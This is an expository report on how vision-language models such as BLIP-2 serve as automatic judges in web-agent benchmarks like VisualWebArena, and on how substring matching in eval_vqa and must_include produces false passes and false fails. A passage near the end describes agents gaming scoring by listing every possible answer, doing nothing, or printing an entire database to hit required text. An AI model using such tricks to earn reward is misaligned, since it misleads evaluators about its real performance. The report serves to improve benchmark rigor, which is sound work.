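# Vision-language models as automatic judges of image questions in agent evaluation, and how they fail

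## Why some agent results have to be judged from an image

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Researchers who test AI agents use such models as automatic judges. They show the model a picture from the end of an agent's attempt, ask a question about it, and use the answer to mark the attempt as a success or failure. They use this method for tasks whose results can't be checked by comparing text, such as buying a garment of a certain colour. It is cheap and needs no human to score the attempts, but it also makes mistakes, which go directly into the published scores.

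An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions. The agents in this report work mostly on web pages, where they click, type, scroll and open addresses until they stop, with or without giving a written answer. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the pages seen, the actions taken and any final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that different agents are tested on the same work.

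Web tasks are usually scored by running code on the site's final state, because an agent can reach the same product page by many routes and requiring one sequence of clicks would reject the others. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adopts this procedure from WebArena, an earlier benchmark of 812 mostly text-based tasks. After the agent finishes, a program extracts the content of designated page elements and compares it with the expected content. For example, if the task was to change a price, the program checks that the new price appears.

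Checking the end state with code only works if the site's contents stay the same between runs. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that pages and data on live websites change. Benchmarks of this kind therefore run their own copies of the sites, with frozen contents. Checking only the end state also misses mistakes in how the agent got there. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe agents that are told to buy the cheapest item of some kind, but search for it and buy the first result without comparing prices. The scoring code passes these attempts.

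### VisualWebArena

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extends WebArena to tasks that require looking at pictures. It has 910 tasks on three self-hosted sites: Classifieds, a second-hand marketplace with 65,955 listings; Shopping, a store with products and photographs taken from Amazon; and Reddit, a forum with 31,464 posts. About a quarter of the tasks include an image in the instruction. One task shows the agent a photograph of a man and asks it to add clothing like his to a wish list.

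Six graduate students wrote 314 task templates with blanks for things like the item and the price range, then filled in the blanks in different ways to make the 910 tasks. They deliberately made 46 of the tasks impossible. On those, the correct result is for the agent to stop and explain why the task cannot be done.

The annotators also wrote a reward function by hand for each task, R: S × A → {0, 1}, where S is the set of possible states of the site and A is the set of actions. It returns 1 at the final step if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right hoodie but doesn't check out gets the same 0 as one that never leaves the home page. An agent's score on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks with a reward of 1.

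The first results are out of date, but they show how much the tasks depend on seeing the images. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks from page text alone and 12.75% when automatically written descriptions of the images were added. GPT-4V, which received screenshots with every clickable element numbered, completed 16.4%, and GPT-4o later completed 19.8%. Seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks.

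Agents have since closed much of that gap. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) reports 48.7% with two modest open-weight models and lists 52.9% for WALT, an agent built on GPT-5. Andrade and colleagues reached 54%, but they used corrected scoring code, so their figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

### Checks on text

Koh and colleagues used four text checks to build the reward functions for tasks that end in a written answer. Here, a\* is the expected answer and â is the agent's answer.

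- **exact_match** returns 1 only if â = a\*. It suits numerical answers. If the expected answer is "3", then "3" passes and "There are 3" fails.
- **must_include** returns 1 if every element of a\* occurs somewhere in â. With the expected elements 1.99, 2.50 and 10.00, the answer "$1.99, $2.50, $10.00" passes, and so would the same prices in another order. This is substring matching: the code looks for the expected characters anywhere in the reply.
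- **must_exclude** is the converse, and returns 0 if any forbidden element turns up. The same list of prices passes when the forbidden elements are 1.50 and 2.00.
- **fuzzy_match** sends both answers to a language model, originally GPT-4 Turbo, and asks whether they mean the same. The model has to reply "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only the first earns a reward. An example is a task that asks for a comment describing an image, where two good comments may share few words. The explanations for impossible tasks go through this check too.

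The same functions work on web pages. For a task that changes something on a site, the evaluator has the address of a page and a locator, a rule for picking out the relevant element. It opens the page, extracts the element and applies a text check to it. One task is to buy the least expensive red blanket in a given category. The evaluator opens the agent's latest order and checks for the product code B0983XCYK6 and the word "Red". Another task is to change the price on a car listing, and the evaluator accepts either "$25000" or "$25,000".

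### Outcomes that only a picture can confirm

The blanket task has a single right product, which the annotators could look up in advance. Koh and colleagues give "Buy me a green hoodie under $10" as their example of an open-ended task, where many products would qualify and listing all their IDs is infeasible.

None of the four text checks solves this problem. An exact match needs a single correct answer, and here there are many. A must_include check for the word "green" can reject a green hoodie because the seller may not have written the colour down, even if it is plain in the photograph. It can also accept a red hoodie if the description lists green among six available colours. A must_exclude check would need a list of everything that is not a green hoodie. A fuzzy_match check compares two pieces of text, but the evidence here is a photograph. Ordinary code can still check the price limit,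 but not the colour or the kind of garment.

A benchmark designer could avoid the difficulty by writing narrower tasks. Miyai and colleagues partly did this when they told their annotators to remove ambiguity from tasks and scoring, and only 12 of their 532 tasks require a screenshot. WebArena-Verified, a revised edition of WebArena by the software company ServiceNow, replaced both substring matching and judging by language models with exact comparison by data type.

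This makes the scores more reliable but changes what they measure, because people do ask for "a green hoodie" without caring which one. Andrade and colleagues give the example of a request for the least expensive opaque phone case. A person can usually tell whether a case is opaque enough, but it is hard to write a rule for this. In the newest benchmark in this line, Kerboua and colleagues check the site's database with code wherever they can, but still use a language model to judge criteria that neither the database nor the agent's actions can settle.

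Comparing images directly solves a different problem. VisualWebArena has a function for it, eval_fuzzy_image_match, which measures how similar an image on the page is to one known target. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure that Zhou Wang and three colleagues published in 2004. For two image patches x and y its standard form is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

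where μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the division stable. Software computes this for small windows across the two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold t between 0 and 1.

For instance, Koh and colleagues use this comparison in a task that gives the agent several images and asks it to post each in the most closely related forum. The annotators have the images, so the code can compare the picture in the new post with the original, and the threshold allows small differences between the copies.

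SSIM doesn't help with the hoodie, because it compares patterns of light and dark at matching positions. Two photographs of different green hoodies, one worn by a model and one flat on a table, can score very low, while a green hoodie and a red one in the same pose may score high. The evaluator needs a test for a property that many different images share.

Visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image, provides such a test. The question might be whether the garment in a product photograph is green. In captioning, by contrast, a model describes an image without being asked anything specific, so an accurate caption such as "a person in a hooded sweatshirt" may leave out the colour. VisualWebArena's VQA function, eval_vqa, sends an image and a question to a vision-language model (originally BLIP-2) and checks whether the reply contains the expected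 answer.

A judge is any model whose output decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Examples are BLIP-2 when eval_vqa calls it and GPT-4 Turbo when fuzzy_match calls it. The scripted evaluator is the hand-written code around the judge, which fetches the right page and turns the judge's reply into a 0 or a 1.

### Why errors in the score matter

A false pass is a failed attempt scored as a success, and a false fail is a successful attempt scored as a failure. If the task is to buy a green hoodie, a score of 1 for buying a blue one is a false pass, and a score of 0 for buying a green one is a false fail.

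Ambiguous instructions and annotation errors can occur without a visual judge. Miyai and colleagues estimate that about 20% of WebArena tasks have one or the other. In one task, the agent is told to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20, but the expected answer is that the site cannot sort by rating. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing.

VisualWebArena had similar problems. Andrade and colleagues compared its original evaluators with human labels on a separate set of trajectories. Humans agreed with 85% of the evaluators' passes, but the evaluators passed only 58% of the attempts that humans considered successful. These figures cover all the scoring code, not just the visual part. The faults the group repaired included text-handling bugs, evaluators that did not match their instructions, and wrong expected answers. After the repairs,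 the evaluators passed 92% of the attempts that humans considered successful and none that humans considered failures.

Errors of that size distort comparisons between agents. The original evaluators passed about 58% of true successes and 4% of true failures, so an agent with a true success rate s would have had an expected score of 0.58s + 0.04(1 − s). An agent that completed 20% of the tasks would score about 14.8%, and one that completed 60% would score about 36.4%, so a lead of 40 points would shrink to about 22. This calculation optimistically assumes the same error rates for both agents. If the code rejects the way one agent phrases its answers, the weaker agent can score higher.

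False fails also matter more as agents improve, because there are more successes to miss. *cotomi Act* (2026) found both false passes and false fails in a non-trivial fraction of WebArena tasks, and had three annotators check every automatic verdict. Its agent then scored 80.4% on a subset of 179 tasks where humans had scored 78.2%. That gap is only four attempts, so a handful of wrong verdicts could erase it. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) still uses VisualWebArena, but adds a separate model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the released evaluators.

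Researchers use the same scores to improve agents as well as to rank them. In rejection sampling, they run an agent many times, keep the trajectories that the scorer passed, and train on those. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes whatever behavior earned it more likely. Kerboua and colleagues propose both uses for their scoring system, and Andrade and colleagues list others, such as choosing which past attempts to put in an agent's memory.

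In rejection sampling, a false pass does more damage than a false fail. If there are plenty of good examples, wrongly rejecting one only wastes some computing time. But a false pass adds a mistake to the training data, such as a run that bought a blue hoodie when the task was to buy a green one.

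## How an image and a yes-or-no question become a score

The function eval_vqa takes an image, a question and an expected answer, and returns 1 or 0. A complete check runs like this:

1. The scripted evaluator opens a page on the benchmark's copy of the site.
2. It uses a locator to find one or more images on that page.
3. It retrieves the images.
4. It sends an image and the question to a vision-language model. Koh and colleagues use BLIP-2-T5XL, a version of BLIP-2 built on the language model Flan-T5-XL.
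5. The model generates some text.
6. The evaluator searches the text for the expected answer and returns 1 if it finds it.

The score does not depend on what the agent says it did. An agent that stops with the message "I have added a green polo shirt" gets no credit if the wish list is empty.

### From the web page to the image

The address in step 1 can be fixed, such as the wish-list page's address, or a function can work it out after the run. The function might return the address of the latest order's page or of the last page the agent visited. Koh and colleagues keep the settings for each task in a separate configuration file.

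The page an evaluator checks determines what counts as finishing the task. One of the students who attempted the tasks put an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list, as instructed. On another task, "Buy the item on the page with a banana theme", a GPT-4V agent put the right item in the cart and began to check out, then stopped because it no longer classified the item as a match. Looking for the picture in the cart would pass both attempts, so the evaluator needs to open the wish list for the first task and the latest order for the second to fail them correctly.

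The locator then selects elements in the page's code. It can select every img element, or only those with the class .product-image-photo, a label that the shop's code attaches to product photographs. Selecting every img element also collects logos, banners and pictures of recommended products. The narrower locator avoids these but works only if the site labels its pictures consistently.

BLIP-2 receives only the picture, not the title, price or description next to it on the page. If the seller calls a shirt "forest green", the model can't use that. Anything the photograph doesn't show needs a separate check.

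### How BLIP-2 turns an image into text

In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an existing vision model to an existing language model by training a small network between them. They kept both models frozen, meaning their parameters did not change during training. In the version with Flan-T5-XL and the larger of two image encoders, they trained 107 million of the 4.1 billion parameters.

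The image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Li and colleagues pre-trained BLIP-2 with images of 224 × 224 pixels and squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 squares per image. The encoder also computes one vector for the whole picture, for a total of 257. Hugging Face's *BLIP-2*, the documentation for a widely used implementation of the model, also lists 224 × 224 pixels as the default image size.

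At this resolution, a product photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to less than a quarter of its width before the encoder processes it. A shirt's colour is still easy to make out, but lettering 20 pixels high shrinks to less than 5 pixels and is probably illegible.

The trained network in the middle is the Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer. It condenses the 257 vectors into 32. It starts from 32 query vectors, which are parameters learned in training and so are the same for every picture. Each query gathers information from the image by cross-attention, whose standard form for a query q is

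αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),  z = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are two learned transformations of image vector i, and d is the length of q and kᵢ. The query gives a large weight αᵢ to the parts of the image whose kᵢ resemble it, and z is the weighted average of what those parts contain. The Q-Former has 12 layers and does this in every other one. The queries also exchange information with each other along the way.

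The result, which Li and colleagues call Z, is 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers in total. With the default settings in Hugging Face's implementation, the image encoder outputs 257 × 1,408 = 361,856 numbers, about 15 times as many. The bottleneck is meant to pass on what is useful for producing text and drop the rest, so that the language model has less to process.

A linear layer then converts each of the 32 vectors to the same number of dimensions as Flan-T5's word vectors. The program puts them in front of the question, and Flan-T5 processes the whole sequence as if the image were 32 extra words. Flan-T5 never received images in its own training, but it can answer the question because its developers trained it to follow written instructions.

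The Q-Former's training determines which image details pass through the bottleneck. Li and colleagues used 129 million images with captions, some from the web and some written by an earlier model. Before connecting the language model, they trained the Q-Former to match captions to images and to generate captions. They then attached Flan-T5 and trained the Q-Former further, so that its 32 vectors helped Flan-T5 complete the text that went with the image. The training therefore mainly rewarded keeping details that captions often mention, such as a man's green shirt, over those they seldom mention, such as the number of buttons on his collar.

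In this general-purpose model, the Q-Former does not receive the question, so it produces the same 32 vectors for an image whatever the evaluator asks. Only Flan-T5 combines those vectors with the question. If a detail is missing from the vectors, rephrasing the question cannot recover it.

Li and colleagues also built versions of BLIP-2 tuned for visual question answering. These feed the question into the Q-Former, so it can focus on the relevant parts of the image, and use images of 490 × 490 pixels. On VQAv2, a standard test of questions about everyday photographs, the tuned version with Flan-T5-XL scored 81.6%, while the general model scored 63.0%. The tuned version was also trained on VQAv2's training questions, so its design does not explain the whole difference. Koh and colleagues name only "BLIP-2-T5XL" and also use it for captions, which suggests that their judge is the general model.

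### One model for captions and answers

Hugging Face's *blip2 flan t5 xl*, the documentation page for this version, describes the model's goal as predicting the next piece of text, given the image vectors and the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For an image x, a prompt p and a reply made of the tokens w₁, …, w_T, the probability of the reply is

P(w₁, …, w_T | x, p) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Z(x), p)

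The same formula applies to captions and answers, and the prompt determines which the model is likely to produce. The most likely continuation is a description of the picture after "a photo of", and a brief answer after "Question: Is this shirt green? Short answer:". Li and colleagues use these prompt formats for captioning and for question answering with Flan-T5.

VisualWebArena uses BLIP-2 both as a judge and to write the captions that many of the tested agents receive for the images on a page. Koh and colleagues compared its captions with LLaVA's by giving each set to a GPT-3.5 agent. The agent completed 2.97% of the tasks with BLIP-2 and 2.75% with LLaVA, a difference of two tasks in 910. They kept BLIP-2, which was also smaller and needed less memory, by their account about 12 GB on a graphics card. They report no such comparison for BLIP-2 as a judge.

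In one task, the agent is given a photograph of a city and has to find that city's forum. BLIP-2 captioned the photograph "city skyline with many tall buildings", and the agent that relied on the caption failed. GPT-4V, which was given the photograph itself, identified Pittsburgh from the company logos on the towers. An evaluator can ask BLIP-2 about the logos directly, but BLIP-2 still has to be able to make them out.

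Using one model for both the captions and the verdicts risks repeating the same error in both. If BLIP-2 mistakes a turquoise shirt for a green one, its caption may lead the agent to choose the shirt, and its answer as judge may then approve the choice. The judge is therefore least likely to catch the mistakes that the captions caused. Koh and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but it should happen less with agents that also process the images with their own model.

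### Why the reply may be something other than "yes" or "no"

BLIP-2 generates its answer with Flan-T5, which can produce any sequence of tokens in its vocabulary, so it has no separate outputs for "yes" and "no". Adding "(yes/no)" to the question or ending the prompt with "Short answer:" makes "yes" and "no" more likely, but the model can still reply "green" or "a polo shirt".

The way a program picks the reply matters too. In their tests of question answering, Li and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial replies at each step (here five) and extends the most promising ones. They also set a length penalty of −1 to favour short replies. In the usual implementation, the program ranks a finished reply of T tokens by

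log P(reply) / T^λ

where λ is the length penalty. With λ = −1, this equals T · log P. Suppose the reply "yes" has a probability of 0.3, and "yes it is", at three tokens, has a probability of 0.4. Their ranks are 1 × log 0.3 ≈ −1.2 and 3 × log 0.4 ≈ −2.7, so the program returns "yes" even though the longer reply is more probable. This shortens the reply but puts no limit on which words it contains.

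Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is unlikely to help here, though it can show many language models the desired format. Li and colleagues found that BLIP-2 answered no better with examples, which they attributed to training data that had only one image and one text per sample.

A program can force a choice, but it has to use the model differently. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) uses a larger version of BLIP-2 in both ways. For open questions, the model generates text freely. For multiple-choice questions, the program computes the log-likelihood of each listed choice and takes the highest. Applied to a yes-or-no question q, that would be

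answer = argmax over c ∈ {"yes", "no"} of log P(c | x, q)

The two methods can give different results for the same picture. If BLIP-2 gives "green" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.35 and "no" 0.05, free generation will probably return "green", while forced choice returns "yes". Forced choice always gives a usable answer, and the gap between the two likelihoods roughly indicates how clear the case was. But forced choice also returns "yes" or "no" for a photograph with no shirt in it, where free generation might have revealed the problem.

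VisualWebArena uses free generation. Let g(x, q) be the text that BLIP-2 generates for image x and question q, and let a\* be the expected answer. Then

eval_vqa(x, q, a\*) = 1 if a\* occurs in g(x, q), and 0 otherwise.

This is the same substring matching that must_include applies to an agent's written answer. Koh and colleagues' definition omits the exact prompt around the question, the search settings, and whether "Yes" matches "yes", all of which are left to the code. Anyone who reimplements the function from the definition alone has to choose these details, so two versions may score the same attempt differently.

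### The polo-shirt task

One task that Koh and colleagues publish with its scoring code pairs a photograph of a man with the instruction "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The evaluator opens the address /wishlist and applies the locator ".wishlist .product-image-photo", which selects only the product photographs inside the wish list. It then calls eval_vqa twice on the selected photographs, with the questions "Is this a polo shirt? (yes/no)" and "Is this shirt green? (yes/no)". The expected answer to both is "yes".

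A blue polo shirt does not satisfy the instruction and neither does a green T-shirt, so both calls have to return 1. For a wish list with a single product photograph x, the score is the product of the two results:

score = eval_vqa(x, q₁, "yes") × eval_vqa(x, q₂, "yes")

where q₁ is the question about the type of shirt and q₂ the question about its colour. If the wish list holds several products, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining the replies about different pictures.

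The table gives the score for four products, assuming that BLIP-2 answers every question correctly with a single word.

| Product on the wish list | Polo shirt? | Green? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green polo shirt | yes | yes | 1 |
| Navy polo shirt | yes | no | 0 |
| Green T-shirt | no | yes | 0 |
| Green polo shirt in a child's size | yes | yes | 1 |

The pass in the last row is doubtful because the man could not wear that shirt. Neither question covers size, and a product photograph may not show it.

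An annotator looked at the photograph of the man while writing the task, decided that a green polo shirt was what mattered, and put that into the questions. BLIP-2 does not receive the photograph in either call, so it can check the new garment only against the annotator's description.

### What the question writer decides

Before VisualWebArena, TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph had already evaluated text-to-image models by asking a visual question answering model whether a generated picture showed what the prompt described. In VisualWebArena, the annotators who wrote the tasks also wrote the questions, and so decided what would count as success.

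The biggest decision was which attributes to ask about. "Something like what the man is wearing" could refer to the shirt's type, colour, exact shade, sleeves, fit or pattern. With only two questions, about type and colour, a green polo shirt with a cartoon duck print can pass. A third question about the pattern would exclude it, but each added question may also reject a shirt that a reasonable person would accept. The agent has to work from the instruction and the photograph, without knowing which attributes the evaluator checks.

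The wording of the questions also affects the score. "Is this shirt green?" assumes that the picture shows a shirt, which is safe only because another question covers the type of garment. Combining them into "Is this a green polo shirt?" would take one call to BLIP-2 instead of the two in the published version, but a "no" would not show which requirement had failed. If the annotator instead asked "What colour is this shirt?" and expected "green", the replies "olive" and "teal" would be rejected without anyone having decided whether those shades should count. With a yes-or-no question, whether they count depends on BLIP-2's answer.

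Some questions are also much harder for the model than others. Koh and colleagues rate their tasks by visual difficulty. Recognising colours, shapes and common objects counts as easy, while reading small text and making out fine details count as hard. The ratings are for the agent's work, but the judge may have to see the same things. If a task depends on a small logo, BLIP-2 has to find that logo in a 224-pixel copy of the picture to answer a question about it, even when the agent runs on a far stronger model.

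Other requirements shouldn't be checked with a question about a picture. For "Buy me a green hoodie under $10", two eval_vqa calls could check the colour and the kind of garment. The price needs a numerical check on the order, and the size, if the user gave one, needs a text check. The page the evaluator opens determines whether it verifies that the agent completed the purchase. The visual questions can't make up for a missing check, so if an annotator forgets the price, a $40 green hoodie could still pass.

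Even the colour can need a text check. Shops often sell one product in several colours and show a single photograph for all of them. An agent could order the red version of a hoodie whose main picture is green, and BLIP-2 would still correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the hoodie in the picture is green. The red-blanket evaluator avoids this problem because it also checks the order text for the colour. An annotator who relies on eval_vqa has to make sure the photograph shows the version the agent chose.

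## What goes wrong when the reply is searched for a word

eval_vqa searches BLIP-2's reply for the expected characters, regardless of what the reply means. Any reply other than a plain "yes" or "no" can therefore be scored incorrectly, even when it describes the picture correctly.

Koh and colleagues do not report how often BLIP-2 gives such replies. Their questions end in "(yes/no)", which should keep most replies to one word, so the problem is probably uncommon with BLIP-2. It becomes more likely if someone uses the function for questions about colours or numbers, or replaces BLIP-2 with a model that writes longer replies.

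### Replies that contain the word but not the answer

The replies in this table are invented. Each contains the expected answer but doesn't support it, and eval_vqa would return 1 for all of them. The last column shows the result of a whole-word match, a common fix that accepts the expected answer only if no letter or digit comes directly before or after it.

| Question | Expected | Reply | Where the match is | Whole-word match |
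|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shirt green? | yes | a polyester shirt | pol**yes**ter | fails |
| Is he wearing sunglasses? | yes | his eyes are visible | e**yes** | fails |
| Is there a logo on this shirt? | no | unknown | unk**no**wn | fails |
| Is there a logo on this shirt? | no | I don't know | k**no**w | fails |
| What colour is this hoodie? | red | a brightly colored hoodie | colo**red** | fails |
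| Who is in the photograph? | man | a woman | wo**man** | fails |
| How many buttons are there? | 1 | 10 | **1**0 | fails |
| How many litres does it hold? | 1 | 1.5 | **1**.5 | passes |
| What colour is this hoodie? | green | not green | not **green** | passes |
| Is this shirt green? | yes | yes or no | **yes** or no | passes |

"No" is a riskier expected answer than "yes" because its two letters occur in many phrases that express doubt, such as "not sure", "cannot tell" and "no idea". If "no" earns the reward, a judge that can't make out the picture may pass the agent. An annotator can avoid this by wording the question so that success means "yes". For example, "Is this shirt plain?" is safer than "Is there a logo on this shirt?", because those doubtful replies then fail.

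A reply that repeats the question also passes whichever answer is expected, because "(yes/no)" contains both. With some language models, the software returns the prompt and the reply as one piece of text, and the programmer has to remove the prompt. If someone replaces BLIP-2 with such a model and forgets this step, the check will pass every attempt, whatever is in the picture. A blank expected answer has the same effect, since programming languages treat the empty string as part of every string.

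The idea that an answer should get credit despite extra words is older than language models. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a question-answering contest called TREC-8, in which people judged short passages of text. NIST's *Assessor Instructions* told them to accept a passage that contained the answer along with unrelated material. But if the other text interfered with recognising the answer, they were to "probably judge no". Substring matching automates the rule about extra material but leaves out the exception, so it can accept "yes or no" as a yes, which a person would not.

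### Correct replies that lack the word

Substring matching also rejects good replies. If the expected answer to "Is this shirt green?" is "yes", then "it is", "correct" and "green" all fail. If the expected answer is "3", then "three" fails, and if it is "blue", then "navy" fails. "Yes" with a capital letter fails too, unless the code ignores case. An empty reply always fails, even if a software fault in the judge caused it, so the fault lowers the agent's score.

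Researchers have studied this kind of error mainly in tests of visual question answering, where the model that answers is the one being tested. The usual measure, VQA Accuracy, requires an exact match between the model's answer and answers that people wrote. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) collected 400 answers, 300 of them from BLIP-2, that at least four of five human raters had called correct but that matched at most one of ten reference answers.

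The researchers sorted the 400 answers by cause, sometimes giving one answer several causes. In 34% of cases, the question had several good answers. For example, the sticks in a skier's hands are for both balance and pushing. In 28%, the answer differed from the references in detail or wordiness, such as "on the right" instead of "right". Synonyms accounted for 21%, and vague or unanswerable questions for 18%. In 8%, the researchers disagreed with the raters and thought the answer was wrong.

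Substring matching would mark some of the wordy answers correct, since "on the right" contains "right". It doesn't help with synonyms or questions with several good answers, but yes-or-no questions avoid most of those problems.

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit of the same problem with newer models. It tested six vision-language models on six benchmarks and collected 37,033 answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, then judged whether each answer was equivalent to a reference answer, using the question but not the image. Asked which airline a jet on a runway belonged to, one model answered "Air France" and received an official score of 0 because the reference was "Airfrance".

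To check the audit, people reviewed 570 of the cases. When DeepSeek-Chat had marked an answer acceptable, they agreed 97.6% of the time. A second language model repeated the whole audit and accepted 33.7% of the supposed errors, compared with 31.5% for DeepSeek-Chat.

The share of acceptable answers among the errors varied a great deal between benchmarks. For the four open-weight models, it was:

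- 28% to 48% on ST-VQA and 21% to 32% on TextVQA, which both ask about writing in photographs;
- 19% to 46% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents;
- 0% to 4% on the machine-written part of ChartQA, where most answers are numbers.

The scores changed less, because errors are only part of all answers. InternVL3, the model with the 48% figure, rose from 84.3% to 91.8% on ST-VQA after the correction. On three of the benchmarks, the average correction was larger than the smallest gap between models ranked next to each other, but the order of the models hardly changed.

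As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors can come from the word matching. GPT-5.4 scored 95.5% on a sample of 200 DocVQA questions, and seven of the nine answers marked wrong (78%) were acceptable. The percentage is very uncertain with so few answers, but someone who studied those nine to find out what GPT-5.4 gets wrong would mostly be looking at scoring mistakes.

These rates don't apply directly to eval_vqa. The official scores in the audit used exact matching, a measure of spelling similarity, or a 5% tolerance on numbers. Substring matching is more lenient than exact matching and would accept "The answer is 42". Ye and colleagues also grouped yes-or-no answers with numbers and dates, where 21% of the rejected answers were acceptable, compared with 36% for text copied from the image and 39% for lists. They audited only rejected answers, so their study doesn't measure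 how many wrong answers passed.

### When the agent writes the text that the code searches

In eval_vqa, the agent can influence the reply only through the picture it leaves on the page, so it can't add the word "yes" to the text that the evaluator searches. The must_include check uses the same kind of matching on the agent's own answer, where the agent chooses every character. There, an answer that covers every possibility is a bigger concern than an accidental spelling match.

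Suppose the task is to find the colour of the cheapest hoodie in a shop. The reply "red, blue, green, black, white or grey" passes if any of the six is right. If the expected answer is a single digit, the reply "0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9" always passes. An annotator can add a must_exclude check to reject replies that contain wrong colours, but has to think of all of them.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested the weakness of substring matching with agents that made no attempt to do the tasks. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three requirements for substring matching: it must handle negation, such as "not"; an agent must not be able to pass by listing all possible answers; and the expected answer must be complex enough that an agent can't guess it. Of the ten benchmarks they checked, the two that use substring matching,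 WebArena and τ-bench, failed all three requirements.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. It compares the final state of a database with the expected state, and for some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text. An agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On those tasks the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay as it is. For comparison, an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

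Zhu and colleagues then tried an agent that printed the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. An agent that did nothing would also have passed most of these, and substring matching added only 2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the shop tasks. Few τ-bench tasks depend on required text alone, so a benchmark with more such tasks would be more vulnerable to this kind of agent.

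Faults in the scoring of answers inflated agents' results on WebArena by an estimated 1.4% to 5.2%. Some of this came from substring matching, which accepts any answer that contains the expected text, whatever else it contains. Some came from the language model that judges answers to impossible tasks, because it accepted empty replies. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks.

A few points of error in the score may not matter much when all the agents are trying to do the tasks, but they matter more when the score is also the training reward, because listing several answers then earns more reward than committing to one.

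The checklist is also useful for a visual judge, although Zhu and colleagues did not apply it to one. A yes-or-no answer is very easy to guess, and here it is the judge, not the agent, that can guess it. A judge that replied "yes" without using the picture would pass every check whose expected answer is "yes".

### Stricter matching and longer lists of accepted answers

Several fixes make the matching more reliable, but none corrects a model's misreading of the image. If BLIP-2 mistakes a navy shirt for a green one and replies "yes" when asked whether the shirt is green, better matching will still find the "yes".

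A whole-word match takes almost no extra work and prevents matches inside longer words, as the table shows. However, it rejects "hoodies" when the expected answer is "hoodie", and it doesn't handle negation. A stricter rule is to convert the reply to lower case, remove the punctuation and require the result to equal "yes". This correctly rejects "yes or no" but wrongly rejects "yes, it is".

The annotator can recover the good replies by listing more accepted answers, such as "yes", "yes it is" and "it is". Ye and colleagues compared this repair with trimming the models' answers, for instance by cutting "The answer is" from the front, on 166,731 answers from the open-weight models. Trimming raised the official scores by 0.26 percentage points, and expanding the accepted forms of the reference answers raised them by 1.06 points. Doing both raised them by 1.34 points and made only four correct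 answers fail. The computation took 45 seconds and required no new calls to a vision-language model.

Even so, the combined repair recovered only 17% of the acceptable answers the audit had found. The others were paraphrases or alternative names, which simple rules can't recognize. Yes-or-no replies vary much less than the answers in the audit, so a short list should work better for eval_vqa.

The code can also return three results instead of two: 1 if the reply matches the list for "yes", 0 if it matches the list for "no", and "unreadable" otherwise. The benchmark's operator could then repeat the question or have a person look at the picture. This takes some human time, but it keeps an empty reply or "I don't know" from counting as evidence about the agent. The operator can also tell from the number of unreadable replies how well the judge suits the task.

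Rewording a judge's prompt to get tidier replies can also change its verdicts. Ye and colleagues tried seven harmless variations of a prompt, such as asking for "a brief, exact answer" in place of "a short exact answer only". For Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, an average of 6% of the verdicts on ST-VQA flipped, and 29% of those on a benchmark of infographics.

### A second model to interpret the reply

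A language model can recognise that "it is" means "yes" and that "not green" doesn't mean "green". Mañas and colleagues built a scoring method of this kind, LAVE. The prompt contains the question, the reference answers, the answer to be scored and eight solved examples. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which the program converts to a score:

s = (r − 1) / 2

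LAVE scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for ambiguous questions and incomplete answers. Mañas and colleagues compared LAVE with human ratings of about 22,000 answers, and its scores followed the human ones more closely than those of VQA Accuracy or any other measure they tried. The measures they tried that compare the meaning of two texts did worse than exact matching. Such measures give a high score to "there is no dog" when the reference is "there is a dog", because the sentences are nearly the same.

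Yes-or-no questions were particularly hard for LAVE, and Mañas and colleagues wrote a separate set of examples for them. Adding a description of the image to the prompt didn't help much. For eval_vqa, the second model would have the question and BLIP-2's reply but not the picture. It could interpret "green" as a yes to "Is this shirt green?", but it could not detect the error if the shirt were navy.

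The second model also makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. The language model accepted this answer, although a check for the number 63 would have caught the error.

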